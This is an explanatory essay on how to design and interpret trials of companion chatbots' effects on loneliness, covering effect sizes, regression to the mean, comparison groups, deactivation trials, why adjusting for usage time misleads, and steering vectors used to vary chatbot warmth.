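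Statistical corrections for testing many outcomes make real effects easier to miss. That is acceptable when a company wants to advertise a benefit, but less so when the outcome is a possible harm. A sensible plan for a companion chatbot trial would have one primary outcome, such as loneliness after three months, and a short list of possible harms, each reported with its confidence interval whether or not the result is statistically significant.

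### Reading the size of an effect

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, give an early account of the same trial. They averaged the 8-item UCLA scale so that scores ran from 1 to 4, and the SD was 0.77. To convert an effect from SD units into points, one multiplies it by the SD:

0.1 SD × 0.77 = 0.077, or about 0.08 points

On the 8-to-32 version of the scale, this is 8 × 0.077, or about 0.6 points. The average would move that much if six in ten people changed one of their eight answers by one step.

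To judge whether a change in score is large enough for patients to notice, medical researchers usually use an anchor, a simple question that patients answer about their own progress. *Establishing minimally clinically important differences for the orthostatic hypotension questionnaire (OHQ)* applied this method to people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up. Patients rated their symptoms since treatment began as much better, a little better, no different, a little worse or much worse, and the researchers compared these ratings with changes in questionnaire scores. The typical change among people who feel "a little better" can then serve as the threshold for a noticeable improvement. The method works only if the anchor and the questionnaire measure related things, so the researchers required a correlation of about 0.5 between them.

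No one appears to have published such a threshold for loneliness. The closest figure is for reliable change, the smallest change in one person's score that measurement error is unlikely to explain. *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, an analysis of a trial of online cognitive behavioural therapy, puts it at 2.7 to 2.9 points on a 9-item UCLA scale that runs from 9 to 36. That is about 0.3 points per item, four times the 0.08 above. The threshold also depends on how widely scores vary in the sample. The usual formula is:

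smallest reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

Given the SD of 0.77 from Fang and colleagues and the reliability of 0.90 from the therapy trial, the smallest change in one person's loneliness score that can be distinguished from measurement error is 0.67 points. A rise of 0.08 points in one person could not be distinguished from no change.

These thresholds apply to one person's change, though, and a small average change can hide large losses for a few people. Researchers should therefore also report how many people in each group got worse, and how many got better, by more than the threshold. Many people will cross it for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so only the difference between the groups is evidence of an effect.

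Worsening may need a different threshold from improvement. *The Autism Impact Measure (AIM)*, based on an online survey in the United States, estimates that an improvement in symptoms is meaningful at 4.5 points or more, but a deterioration only at 9.9 or more. The intervals around the two figures overlap, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a researcher who used an improvement threshold to count the people a chatbot had harmed could get the number badly wrong.

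### Expectations and natural recovery

People in a chatbot trial know whether they have been talking to a chatbot, whereas a placebo keeps patients in a drug trial from knowing whether they received the drug. Those who hoped for a chatbot and were given word puzzles instead may feel let down, and those who got the chatbot may report feeling better because they think they should. Expectations can also make the chatbot look worse, since someone who has read about chatbots and mental-health crises may watch themselves for signs of trouble.

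Comparing two versions of a chatbot helps, but participants may still notice which one they have. Kirk and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, and 83.6% of them noticed that it did. Among those whose chatbot had no memory, 33.0% thought it had one. Researchers can record what people believe about their condition, and ask before assignment what they expect a chatbot to do for them. These beliefs and expectations may explain an effect that appears on the questions closest to the study's obvious purpose but not in behaviour. They may also explain an effect found only in people who expected it, although some of those people may have correctly predicted how the chatbot would affect them.

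Recovery that would have happened anyway is a more predictable source of error. People tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, and by the next measurement many have drifted back towards their normal level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Fang and colleagues raise it in connection with their own trial. Its size follows from the retest correlation, which measures how closely people's scores on two occasions agree:

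expected later score = mean + retest correlation × (first score − mean)

Maes and colleagues pooled five studies and estimated a correlation of 0.83 between UCLA scale scores taken one to four weeks apart. Suppose that the average person scores 16 on the 8-to-32 scale, with an SD of 5, and that a company recruits people who score 24. Without any treatment, their expected score a few weeks later is 16 + 0.83 × 8, or 22.6, which is an improvement of 1.4 points, or 0.27 SD. Over two months, the correlation in the Mexico City study was 0.73, which raises the expected improvement to 0.43 SD. A company that measured only its own users would credit all of this improvement to the chatbot.

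Random assignment deals with regression to the mean because both groups recover by the same amount on average, which leaves the difference between them unaffected. Researchers bring the error back if they look only at the people given the chatbot and report that the loneliest improved most, because the loneliest would have improved most without it too. In an observational study, which may have no comparison group, measuring people twice before they start using a chatbot gives a better estimate of their normal level than measuring them once.

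### Questions whose meaning depends on the chatbot

Emotional dependence is one of the main harms that people fear, but it is hard to measure in a trial that compares chatbot use with no use, because people in the comparison group have no chatbot to depend on. If researchers give them the lowest possible score, almost any use will seem to cause dependence, but leaving them out removes the comparison. Zhang and colleagues met a related problem when 108 of their 439 returning participants had stopped using chatbots. They entered zeros for these people's engagement, including on a self-disclosure scale whose lowest answer is 1, then repeated the analysis with only the 331 who still used chatbots and found similar results. A zero is reasonable for minutes of use, but it is harder to interpret for feelings about a product that someone has stopped using.

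In their trial, Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, since the questions would have made little sense earlier. The baseline therefore included any dependence that formed in that week. If one version of the chatbot had created more dependence by then, adjusting for the baseline would have removed some of the effect that the trial was meant to find.

Dependence scales are most useful for comparing groups that all use a chatbot. When some participants don't use one, researchers need questions that everyone can answer at the start and end of the study. Kirk and colleagues, for example, used a 0-to-100 rating of how likely people were to seek out AI for company or support in future. Questions about lost sleep, missed work or neglected friends would also apply to users and non-users alike, and they cover the harms that make dependence worrying.

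Even a loneliness scale may mean something different to people after they use a chatbot. Ruth, the recently widowed ChatGPT user, might start the month agreeing that she has no one to turn to. Four weeks later she may count the chatbot as someone, so her score would fall even though the people in her life are the same. Or she may get used to a chatbot that answers at three in the morning and start to find her sister distant, which would raise her score. Researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in the standard by which people judge themselves. Random assignment does not remove it, because only the group with the chatbot acquires the new standard.

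Statistical tests can pick up some of this. If a scale works the same way on two occasions, each statement should relate to overall loneliness in the same way both times, and equally lonely people should give the same answers. Researchers need both conditions to compare averages. Maes and colleagues describe a sample of Canadian adults and older people in which the UCLA scale failed the first condition over just two weeks. Another questionnaire, the Rasch-Type Loneliness Scale, met both over two weeks in a sample of Canadian adults. One failure does not discredit the most widely used loneliness scale, and none of this involved chatbots, but it is a reason to check whether a scale's meaning stays stable.

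Researchers can also take simpler precautions, such as stating in the instructions whether "people" includes chatbots. They can describe a fictional person's social life and ask participants at the start and the end how lonely that person is. If the chatbot group's answers change and the other group's do not, the chatbot group's standard for loneliness has probably changed.

### Behaviour, usage logs and engagement

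Researchers could detect some of these errors by comparing what people say with what they do. With participants' permission, they could count calls and messages to other people, record attendance at a club, or ask a friend or partner how often they see the participant. Kirk and colleagues also observed whether participants gave up time to say goodbye to their chatbot. If people with a chatbot report feeling less lonely and also see their friends more, expectations alone are unlikely to explain the change. If they feel less lonely but see their friends less, they may have found a satisfactory substitute, or their standard for what counts as lonely may have shifted. Behaviour can also be ambiguous, since fewer phone calls could mean a lost friendship or the end of a long quarrel.

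Usage logs record whether people used the chatbot they were assigned, for how long and at what time of night, which few users could recall accurately. Zhang and colleagues had to rely on users' own estimates and recommend combining such reports with behavioural data. However, logs from one product don't record the use of others. A participant in the comparison group who has no access to Replika can still use ChatGPT, for example. Researchers should ask all participants about other chatbots, because undisclosed use makes the groups more alike and makes both benefit and harm harder to detect.

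Heavy use, which companies already log in detail, doesn't show whether a companion chatbot is doing someone good. A person may use one for three hours a night because it helps or because they can't stop. If someone made friends at a choir and used the chatbot less, the company would record lower engagement. Zhang and colleagues argue that time spent and frequency of use can indicate a successful product without showing whether it displaces human company. Their own measure of intensity of use combines daily minutes with statements such as "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available", and a high score could reflect affection, dependence or both.

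Satisfaction is no better as a substitute for measuring wellbeing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 93.2% of participants agreed that they enjoyed the study, yet a month of personal conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.09 SD) than a month of talking about politics. People can also keep wanting a chatbot after they begin to like it less. A company that used ratings and minutes of use to guide changes to its chatbot would learn how to make it more appealing, but would need to measure wellbeing separately to find out whether users were better off.

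## Trials that compare using a chatbot with not using one

Trials that compare using a chatbot with not using one have produced different results on loneliness. One found benefits for students who used a wellbeing app with a chatbot in it, while another found that people became less lonely when they stopped using ChatGPT. Much of the difference comes from variation in what the people without the chatbot were doing and when the researchers measured loneliness.

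### One chatbot, several comparisons

The influence of the comparison condition is easiest to see in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which included several in one experiment. The researchers paid people recruited online to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot called Jessie, talking to another participant, watching YouTube, or sitting alone with no device, person or pet. Another group talked to Jessie after the researchers told them it was a person. Everyone answered three questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale before and after the 15 minutes, on a 100-point scale where higher means lonelier.

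| What people did for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talked to the chatbot, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talked to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watched YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

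The chatbot's effect is the change among people who talked to it minus the change in the comparison group:

compared with doing nothing: −6.8 − 4.9 = −11.7 points

compared with YouTube: −6.8 − (−3.1) = −3.7 points

compared with another person: −6.8 − (−7.1) = +0.3 points

All three calculations involve the same chatbot, but its effect ranges from a large benefit to none. About 40% of the benefit over doing nothing arises because the people who did nothing became lonelier. The 11.7-point benefit over doing nothing is a poor guide to what a chatbot adds to ordinary life, because few people who lost access to one would spend the evening with nothing else to occupy them.

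De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness "on par only with interacting with another person". The groups were too small to establish this, and the trial shows clearly only that the chatbot did better than doing nothing. The reported means and test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 points in either direction for the difference between the chatbot and the person, which is as large as the chatbot group's entire improvement. For the difference between the chatbot and YouTube, the interval runs from about 8 points in the chatbot's favour to 1 point in YouTube's.

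Exclusions are a further weakness. The researchers dropped 305 of the 601 people they recruited for failing a question about what the survey had asked them. They also dropped the 63% of the deception group who did not believe that Jessie was human. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and average loneliness at the start did range from 32 to 43 across the groups. The results were similar when the researchers put back everyone who had failed the survey question.

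Two larger experiments in the same series give stronger evidence that a conversation immediately reduces loneliness. In one, 1,381 people spent 15 minutes with a caring chatbot, a formal assistant, or a chatbot that could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and correct grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the caring chatbot and 2.1 with the assistant, and hardly changed with the limited one. In the other, the researchers asked 713 people about loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking beforehand had drawn attention to it. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among people who had used the caring chatbot and 36.9 among those who had used the limited one, a difference of 0.40 SD.

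Hopeful expectations are unlikely to explain all of this. In the 15-minute experiment with several comparisons, people felt less lonely after using the chatbot than they had predicted. The same was true of YouTube, which suggests that people underestimate how much distractions in general reduce loneliness.

### Whether the relief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues ran a week-long experiment in April 2024 to test whether the benefit of a 15-minute chat lasted until the next day. They assigned some people to talk for 15 minutes a day to a newer version of Jessie, which ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. The comparison group only answered the three loneliness questions once a day. The main analysis covers the 314 people in the chatbot group and the 362 in the comparison group who completed all seven days.

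In the chatbot group, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 SD. The drop was largest on the first day but recurred every day. Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, by 0.9 points a day with the chatbot and 1.4 points a day without it, so that decline can't be attributed to the chatbot. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins caring.

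The chatbot group's loneliness scores after each conversation were about 5 points lower than the comparison group's, and the gap was statistically significant on four of the seven days. But this compares people who had finished a supportive conversation minutes earlier with people who had just opened a survey. A fairer test of lasting benefit would use the chatbot group's scores from before each conversation, about a day after the previous one. The 5-point gap implies that the comparison group averaged roughly 36, almost the same as the chatbot group's 36.6 before its conversations, so there is no sign that the relief lasted until the next day. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, describes the benefit in its abstract as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

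Uneven dropout weakens the week-long comparison. The chatbot group lost 23% of its members and the comparison group 14%, probably because a daily session took about 20 minutes with the chatbot and less than 90 seconds without it. Anyone who missed a day could not continue. The results were similar when the researchers matched the remaining members of the two groups on demographic characteristics, and when they included people who had dropped out. Matching cannot correct for an unmeasured reason for leaving, such as disliking the conversations.

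A trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) measured loneliness after two weeks instead of after each conversation, and its results were less favourable to the chatbot. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports an early version of the work, which Li and four colleagues published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. They recruited 296 students in their first semester. Some exchanged daily messages with a randomly chosen first-year student they did not know. Others messaged Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The students completed the UCLA scale before the study and again on day 15, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

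404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other two groups. Effort does not seem to explain the gap, since students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were writing to a person or to the chatbot, Sam. These percentages should not be compared with those from other trials, because they depend on where the scale starts. A fall from 24 to 22 on a scale from 8 to 32 is about 8%, but if the same answers were scored from 0 to 24, the fall would be from 16 to 14, which is 12.5%.

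In the short term, students did report less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, which fits the momentary relief in the earlier experiments. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a seminar De Freitas gave in Bangkok, also reports that a chatbot conversation reduced loneliness more than journaling did. A chatbot can therefore do better than a journal when researchers ask people how they feel right afterwards, but no better when they ask about life in general two weeks later.

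The human alternative also differed. In the 15-minute experiment, it was a single chat with an anonymous online worker. In the student trial, it was two weeks of texting with someone at the same university who could become a friend. Students who texted a peer were the most likely to continue after the study ended. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. In the conversations, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. This fits Li's explanation but does not test it, because the researchers did not vary how much support students could give.

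With about 100 students in each group, the trial could not have detected a small advantage of the chatbot over the journal. The margin of error on an unadjusted comparison is about ±0.28 SD. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would reduce it to about ±0.17 SD if starting and final scores correlate at 0.8. The researchers caution that their results do not show that chatbots make people lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, says that students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might be more useful to someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

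### A null average and a story about mechanism

The three-week trial by Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games, a closer match than the comparison activity in most trials. In both groups, people typed alone on a phone or computer every day, using a service that offered rewards and advertised a subscription. This similarity reduces the risk that novelty or a daily routine explains any difference between the groups. The researchers checked screenshots to confirm that people had done their task, which they did on an average of 6.6 days a week. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, 28 people in total.

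The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how people rated their activity's effect on their relationships. They differed only in the desire to connect with others, measured by statements such as "I want or need company right now". On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbot group averaged 1.95 after a week, against 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by day 21. Replika may have made people keener to see their friends, or it may have left them wanting company that it could not provide. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared five outcomes on several occasions.

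The word games may have helped the people who played them a little, since people compare their Wordle scores with friends. That would make Replika look worse by comparison. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of respondents in the word-game group said they had kept playing, while 22% of those in the chatbot group said they had kept using Replika. This is some evidence that people who try Replika at a researcher's request don't quickly get hooked on it.

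Guingrich and Graziano argue that the null average masks a deeper pattern, which they describe with a mediation model. Mediation means that one thing affects another by way of a third. In their model, people who want company anthropomorphise the chatbot, which means that they see it as having humanlike qualities such as consciousness or feelings. Seeing it that way then increases its impact on their social lives. The model estimates each link as a regression coefficient and multiplies the two:

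indirect association = (desire to connect → anthropomorphism) × (anthropomorphism → social impact) = 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16

The total statistical association between wanting company and reporting a social impact is 0.29. Anthropomorphism statistically explains 0.16 of this, a little over half, and the remaining 0.13 is separate from it.

This calculation uses only the 78 people in the chatbot group who completed the trial. They all had Replika, so the calculation cannot show how Replika affected them. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to see it as humanlike. Someone enthusiastic about new technology might believe that Replika has feelings and also report that it changed their life, even if neither belief caused the other. Both ratings came from the same surveys, so it is hard to tell which came first.

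The "social impact" in the model is based on people's own opinions of how harmful or helpful Replika had been for their social interactions and relationships. The researchers measured how far each answer was from neutral in either direction. People who anthropomorphised the chatbot more tended to say that it had helped. But their scores on the separate social health scale, which covers friendships and belonging without mentioning the chatbot, showed no such relationship. People can be wrong about what changed them, as Ruth was when she credited the chatbot for an improvement that a choir had brought about.

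Some people in the word-game group also saw the games as humanlike, and those who did reported a larger social impact. The coefficient was 0.31, almost identical to the 0.30 for Replika. Few people are likely to have formed a relationship with a word game, so part of this link probably reflects how people fill in questionnaires. The groups differed in that people who wanted company were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, but not the word games. That finding may help to identify who becomes attached to a companion, but testing the whole mechanism would require a trial that randomly varies how humanlike the chatbot seems.

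Trials can also compare chatbot use with whatever people normally do. Guingrich and Graziano summarise a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people talked to a general-purpose chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more. Some people in the usual-use group presumably talked to chatbots too, so the trial estimates the effect of using one more, or more personally, rather than of using one at all. This will be true of more trials as chatbots spread.

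None of these trials is large enough to rule out a modest average harm. The French trial, which did find an increase in loneliness, was far larger and so had a much better chance of detecting such a harm.

### An app that sends people back to other people

The most favourable results come from Flourish, an app with a different purpose. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and then recommends an activity, such as a breathing exercise, a walk, a compliment to a friend or a meaningful conversation. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested the app on 486 undergraduates at three US institutions in the autumn of 2024. Half could use it for six weeks and were advised to do so at least twice a week. The others went on a waiting list and had only their college's existing support.

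By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 SD higher on positive feelings such as calm than students without it. They also gained in resilience and sense of belonging. Loneliness fell in both groups, but over six weeks it fell about 0.15 points more with the app, on a three-question scale. Mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of a meaningful life) held steady with the app and declined without it. The researchers found no effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

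Many of these benefits are close to the threshold for statistical significance. Of the trial's eight main wellbeing outcomes, six were significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Under the standard procedure for controlling the false discovery rate, the smallest of eight p-values would have to be below about 0.006, or the sixth smallest below 0.0375. None of the eight outcomes is significant under this procedure. The results are still some evidence of a benefit, because the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and nearly every outcome changed in the expected direction. But students who feel they belong also tend to feel less lonely, so changes in several outcomes are not independent evidence.

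A waiting list is an easy comparison for an app to beat. Students with the app received attention and reminders and knew they had been given something meant to help, while students on the list had none of this. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that general engagement or a wish to please the researchers may explain some of the effects. In the Canadian student trial, the comparison group at least had a daily task, keeping a journal, and their loneliness fell as much as the chatbot group's. The Flourish trial does not show whether the app would have worked better than a one-sentence journal.

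Even if the benefits are real, they may not come from talking to a chatbot. An app that prompts a lonely student to compliment someone encourages human contact rather than replacing it, and Cachia and colleagues suspect that this emphasis on real-life action contributed to the results. They did not test Sunnie and the activities separately. Only 43% of students kept up the suggested two days of use a week throughout the trial, so the results can't show the effects of nightly conversations.

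Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and Julian De Freitas advises it and owns shares. The researchers who recruited students and collected the data reported no conflicts. Similar shares of students completed the final survey in each group (74% with the app and 70% without). Still, an independent trial comparing the app with another intervention would be more convincing.

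### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

All of these trials gave people a chatbot or an activity that the researchers had chosen. A deactivation trial instead randomly assigns some existing users of a product to stop using it for a time. Economists have used this design to study Facebook and Instagram. It would suit research on chatbots because it studies people who chose the product and made it part of their lives. It will also become more necessary as people who have never used a chatbot become harder to find.

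The effect of stopping is the reverse of the effect of starting only if stopping returns people to the state they would have been in had they never started. Suppose that Ruth would score 18 on the 8-to-32 loneliness scale if she had never tried a chatbot. After a year of nightly conversations, she has given up the choir and scores 22. She then joins a deactivation trial and scores 24 after two weeks, because the chatbot is gone and the other singers have stopped inviting her. Starting raised her score by 4 points, and stopping raised it by another 2.

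effect of starting = 22 − 18 = +4 points of loneliness

effect of stopping = 24 − 22 = +2 points of loneliness

Using the chatbot made Ruth lonelier, and so did losing it. A researcher who saw only the second effect might conclude that the chatbot had been good for her. A deactivation trial can also miss a benefit. If talking to a chatbot had taught Ruth how to start conversations with strangers, she would keep that skill after she stopped, and the trial would show no effect even though the chatbot had helped her.

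Trials that introduce a chatbot and trials that remove one also study different people. Trials that remove a chatbot recruit current users, so they leave out anyone who found it upsetting and deleted it after a week. Trials that introduce one can include such people. Current users include people whom the chatbot suits and people who can't stop using it. Both groups may miss it in the first weeks, so a short trial can't separate the distress of giving it up from the effect of living without it.

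A college deciding whether to offer first-year students a chatbot needs a trial that introduces one. A user considering a break, or a regulator considering whether to suspend a product, needs a trial that takes the chatbot away from people who are used to it. Neither design shows what would happen if everybody stopped using chatbots, since a participant who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks still has friends and colleagues who use it.

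### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 625 US ChatGPT users, run between May and July 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT records for messages sent from any device.

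The comparison group took a one-day break so that both groups would have a similar task, while the comparison group's daily lives would change very little. If its members had carried on as usual, they might have guessed that they weren't expected to improve, and more of them might have lost interest.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that stopped using the chatbot for two weeks than in the group that kept using it. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 SD, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.30. The difference persisted, but the intervals overlap too much to show that it grew.

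People who stopped also reported more contact with others in person (by 0.18 SD) and more social support (by 0.10 SD). In daily reports, the gap between the groups in how many people they interacted with widened over the two weeks. Time spent working did not change detectably. These results are evidence against the idea that AI saves people time that they then spend with friends. They fit better with the idea that chatbot use displaces human contact, although in an unexpected way. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT, which gave them some company even though they weren't looking for it.

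Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing, during the break or two weeks later. At follow-up, the estimate for emotional state was 0.08 SD in favour of the people who had stopped, which is compatible with a modest improvement or none. If participants had just been telling the researchers that a break from technology was good for them, their reported mood would probably have improved too. The results suggest that people's social lives changed too little, or too recently, to affect how they felt overall.

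### Who agreed to stop

About 84% of participants in the trial said productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, a fifth had never used it for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore estimates the effect of giving up a general-purpose assistant. For someone who talks to ChatGPT about their marriage every night, the effect of stopping could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

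The recruitment also screened out people who would find it hard to stop. Users had to accept $40 a week to give up AI, so anyone who valued their chatbot more than that, whether because it comforted them or because they felt unable to do without it, would have refused. This matters little for estimating the effect on people who use ChatGPT to draft emails, but a great deal for studying emotional dependence, because the people most likely to suffer from losing a companion are the least likely to volunteer.

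Payment may also have affected who stayed. People who kept to the 14-day break earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day break. In the main study, 86% of the 14-day group and 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey. At the follow-up two weeks later, 76% and 66% remained. The researchers used a statistical method that allows for missing answers if the measured data can account for who is missing. The two-week break would look better than it was if lonely people in the one-day group were especially likely to keep answering surveys, perhaps because they had less else to do, and worse than it was if they were especially likely to leave.

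It is also unclear whether participants had returned to their normal AI use by the follow-up. The 14-day group reported still using AI less than the one-day group, although ChatGPT usage data did not show a significant difference. The lower loneliness at follow-up could therefore reflect social habits that lasted after the break, or continued lower use of AI.

Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their assigned break. Lapses would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the effect of a complete break. The measured effect could also be too large, because the researchers planned the sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. If the true effect is too small for a trial to detect reliably, estimates that reach significance tend to be inflated by chance.

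All of these difficulties would be greater in a deactivation trial of people who talk to Replika every night. The researchers would have to persuade attached users to give up their companion, keep in touch with those who went back to it, and run the trial long enough for the distress of losing it to subside. They would also need to help anyone the break left in crisis.

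## Trials that change how the chatbot behaves

A company deciding how its chatbot should talk has usually already decided to offer one, so a suitable trial gives every participant an AI system and randomly varies a feature such as its warmth, voice or memory. Since all participants get a daily conversation and a new piece of technology, attention and novelty affect the result less than they would in a comparison with a waiting list. But the trial estimates only the effect of the feature, which may be very different from the effect of using the chatbot at all.

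Suppose that loneliness on the 8-to-32 scale would average 20.0 among people without a chatbot, 20.8 with a cold chatbot and 20.9 with a warm one:

effect of warmth = 20.9 − 20.8 = +0.1 points of loneliness

effect of using the warm chatbot = 20.9 − 20.0 = +0.9 points of loneliness

A trial with only the two chatbot groups couldn't show whether chatbots make people more or less lonely. It would find almost no difference between the groups, and the difference would be just as small if both chatbots had made people much less lonely.

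### Voice, text and choice of topic

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT for 28 days through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Within each group, they also randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

Crossing three ways of communicating with three kinds of topic gives nine groups, each with about 109 of the 981 people who finished. Instead of comparing these small groups, the researchers can compare everyone who typed (about 327 people) with everyone who heard the engaging voice, because random assignment spreads the topics evenly across both. They can also use the same 981 people to compare the topics.

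The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people assigned to speak with the chatbot appeared less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to type, although this advantage was smaller among heavier users. Assigned personal topics appeared to make people slightly lonelier. These results came from a statistical model that adjusted for the time each person spent with the chatbot.

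The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, leaves time spent out of the main model. In that model, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness or on contact with other people. People given personal topics still scored slightly lower on emotional dependence (p = 0.05) and problematic use (p = 0.04) than people free to choose their topics. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the study made 16 comparisons (two voices with text, and two kinds of topic with a free choice, on four outcomes each), and chance alone would produce about one result at this level.

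The null result doesn't rule out small effects, and the trial could easily have missed one of 0.1 SD. With about 327 people in each group, the margin of error for comparing two groups is about ±0.15 SD. Adjusting for loneliness at the start reduces it to about ±0.09 SD if starting and final scores correlate at 0.8.

### Why adjusting for time spent misleads

Fang and colleagues were right to drop time spent with the chatbot from the main model. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start of a trial, but how long people then use the chatbot depends on both the version they get and what is happening in their lives. Two people who used different versions for the same number of minutes may therefore differ in other ways.

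In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people get a text chatbot and another 1,000 get a voice chatbot. Half of each group have a bad month for reasons unrelated to the chatbot and end it with a loneliness score of 24, while the other half have a good month and end at 16. Neither the version nor the amount of use affects loneliness. But people having a bad month talk to the chatbot more, and the voice version leads everyone to talk more.

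| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users having a bad month | 300 | 450 |
| Heavy users having a good month | 100 | 300 |
| **Average loneliness of heavy users** | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| Light users having a bad month | 200 | 50 |
| Light users having a good month | 400 | 200 |
| **Average loneliness of light users** | 18.7 | 17.6 |
| **Average loneliness of everyone** | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Average loneliness is the same in both groups, as it should be, because the voice has no effect. Yet heavy users in the voice group are 1.2 points less lonely than heavy users in the text group, and light users are 1.1 points less lonely. A researcher who adjusted for use would therefore wrongly report that the voice reduces loneliness by more than a point. This happens because the voice turned many people who were having a good month into heavy users, so only 60% of heavy users in the voice group were having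 a bad month, against 75% in the text group. The people who remained light users despite the voice were also mostly having a good month.

Adjusting for use can also hide a real effect. Suppose an engaging voice makes people lonelier because they stay in to talk to it instead of seeing friends. Comparing people who talked for the same number of minutes would remove that harm from the estimate, because the extra minutes cause the harm.

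A link between heavy use and loneliness does not measure the effect of heavy use. In the same invented trial, heavy users in both groups are more than 3 points lonelier than light users, although use has no effect on anyone. In the real trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever version they had, but here too a bad month could explain both the extra use and the loneliness. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* (2025) reports that Cathy Mengying Fang herself urged caution, pointing out that the researchers had not controlled how long people used the chatbot and had no comparison group without one.

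Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the trial, which solves only part of this problem. The adjustment accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for someone who lost a friend in the second week and talked to the chatbot more as a result. Analysing the change in loneliness instead of the final score would not help, because both methods give the same coefficient for time spent as long as the model includes the starting score.

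To estimate the effect of heavier use, researchers would have to assign usage time at random, for instance by limiting some people to five minutes a day and allowing others an hour. They would then compare everyone in the two groups, including people who ignored the chatbot. Participants in the existing data averaged just over five minutes a day, and nobody averaged as much as half an hour, so even a causal link at these levels might not hold for someone who talks to a companion for three hours a night.

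### Five settings of warmth

Kirk and colleagues varied how "relationship-seeking" the chatbot was, which is closer to what makes a chatbot a companion. At one extreme, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and took a personal interest in the user. At the other, it was formal and distant.

Kirk and colleagues set the warmth by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. The researchers used nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a friendly reply with a businesslike one, to find a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's own numbers at one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes businesslike replies more likely. Multiplying the vector by a larger number first strengthens the effect.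 The trial used multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0 (the unaltered model), 0.5 and 1.

Written instructions would have been simpler than a steering vector, but users can override them. The researchers simulated users who asked a friendly chatbot halfway through a conversation to behave more like a tool. Friendliness fell by about four points on a ten-point scale in chatbots that relied on instructions, but hardly changed in those with the steering vector. With the steering vector, trial participants therefore can't easily switch themselves to another group.

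The 2,026 UK adults in the trial talked to their assigned chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to personal or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. About nine in ten completed the trial, and dropout was similar across the groups, so selective dropout is much less of a worry than in the trial by Fang and colleagues.

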